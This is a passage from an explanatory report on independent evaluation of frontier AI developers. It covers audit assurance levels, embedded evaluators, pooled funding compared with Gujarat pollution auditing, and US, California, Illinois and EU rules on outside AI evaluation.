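AEF-1 is an attempt by evaluators to agree on minimum conditions for their work. It includes questions about how an evaluation took place and what conflicts of interest the evaluator had. The public knows that SecureBio had only four days with Astra because SecureBio answered these questions, but answering them did not get it more time. If every good evaluator refused such terms, developers might offer better ones, but they could also use less careful evaluators or none.

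Brundage and colleagues propose audits of a whole company, including its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions. They define four levels of assurance, ranging from lower levels at which auditors depend heavily on information from the company to a highest level at which they could rule out any significant deception by it. Brundage and colleagues consider the first level the best of current practice and recommend it for all leading developers. They propose the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers and admit that the third and fourth are not yet feasible.

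To protect auditors' independence, the paper recommends standard terms that would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and a body to oversee auditors, like the one the United States created for accounting firms after Enron. It also recommends waiting periods before people move between developers and auditors, which would reduce conflicts of interest but shrink an already small pool of experts. Evaluators have their own interest in how much evaluation is done. Several of the paper's many authors work for METR, Apollo or Transluce, which could gain work and influence if audits became routine, though their arguments may still be right.

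Charnock and colleagues propose that embedded evaluators work continuously and publish a detailed report at least every three months. A developer that refused a request for information would have to explain why. Evaluators would take serious unresolved problems to the company's board, and in time to a government body if nothing else worked. Serious findings could then reach someone with the power to act on them even if they were redacted from the report.

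Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, are more wary of embedding. They warn that evaluators who routinely work inside developers and on their terms may come to serve the industry rather than the public. They also think current arrangements focus too narrowly on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. For example, a company that uses AI to screen job applicants may also need an independent evaluator.

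Pooled funding is one proposed way to separate whoever pays for an evaluation from whoever carries it out. Developers would pay into a common fund, which would pay the evaluators. Auditors in Gujarat reported far more honestly when a central fund paid them, although the experiment changed three other things at the same time.

Pooled funding would leave several problems unsolved. If an industry body ran the fund, developers would still influence who examined them. Assigning evaluators at random, as in Gujarat, would be difficult because they specialise. An expert on biological weapons, for example, may know little about computer security. The fund would also make little difference to METR, which takes no fees but still needs developers to grant it access.

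### What do the laws require?

Several governments have adopted rules or agreements on outside evaluation.

| Measure | What it does | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 | The developer hires the auditor |
| California SB 813 | Lets the state recognise qualified independent evaluators | No developer has to use one |
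| California AB 1405 | Requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029 | Registration does not change who pays them |
| EU Code of Practice | Commits companies that sign it to outside evaluation of their models | Companies can decline to sign |
| White House accord | Commits six companies to independent review | It is voluntary and has no rules for the reviews |

The Illinois law should give auditors more bargaining power, because large developers will have to use one. But developers will still hire their own auditors, as plants did under Gujarat's old rules. The auditor must check that the developer complies with the law, which requires it to publish a safety framework. Since the developer writes this framework, an auditor might find that it fully followed a weak one.

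Under California's SB 813, an organisation must show that it has expertise, independence and documented methods before the state will recognise it. This could help developers that want a credible evaluator find one. But Gujarat's regulator also certified its auditors, and most of them still understated pollution.

In Europe, a company that has signed the Code can still go without outside evaluators if it looks for qualified ones and finds none. Meta declined to sign the Code. President Trump and leading AI executives signed the one-page White House accord in September 2026. Reuters reported that Trump called it "morally binding". The accord may have had some effect, since OpenAI said its agreements with the four evaluators support its commitments under it.

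The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require large developers to be assessed every six months by a federally licensed organisation. Kalkar and colleagues list it among several proposals that Congress has not passed. A licensed evaluator could risk being less accommodating than METR was in its pilot, provided that a developer who disliked its report could not hire a different licence-holder for the next assessment.
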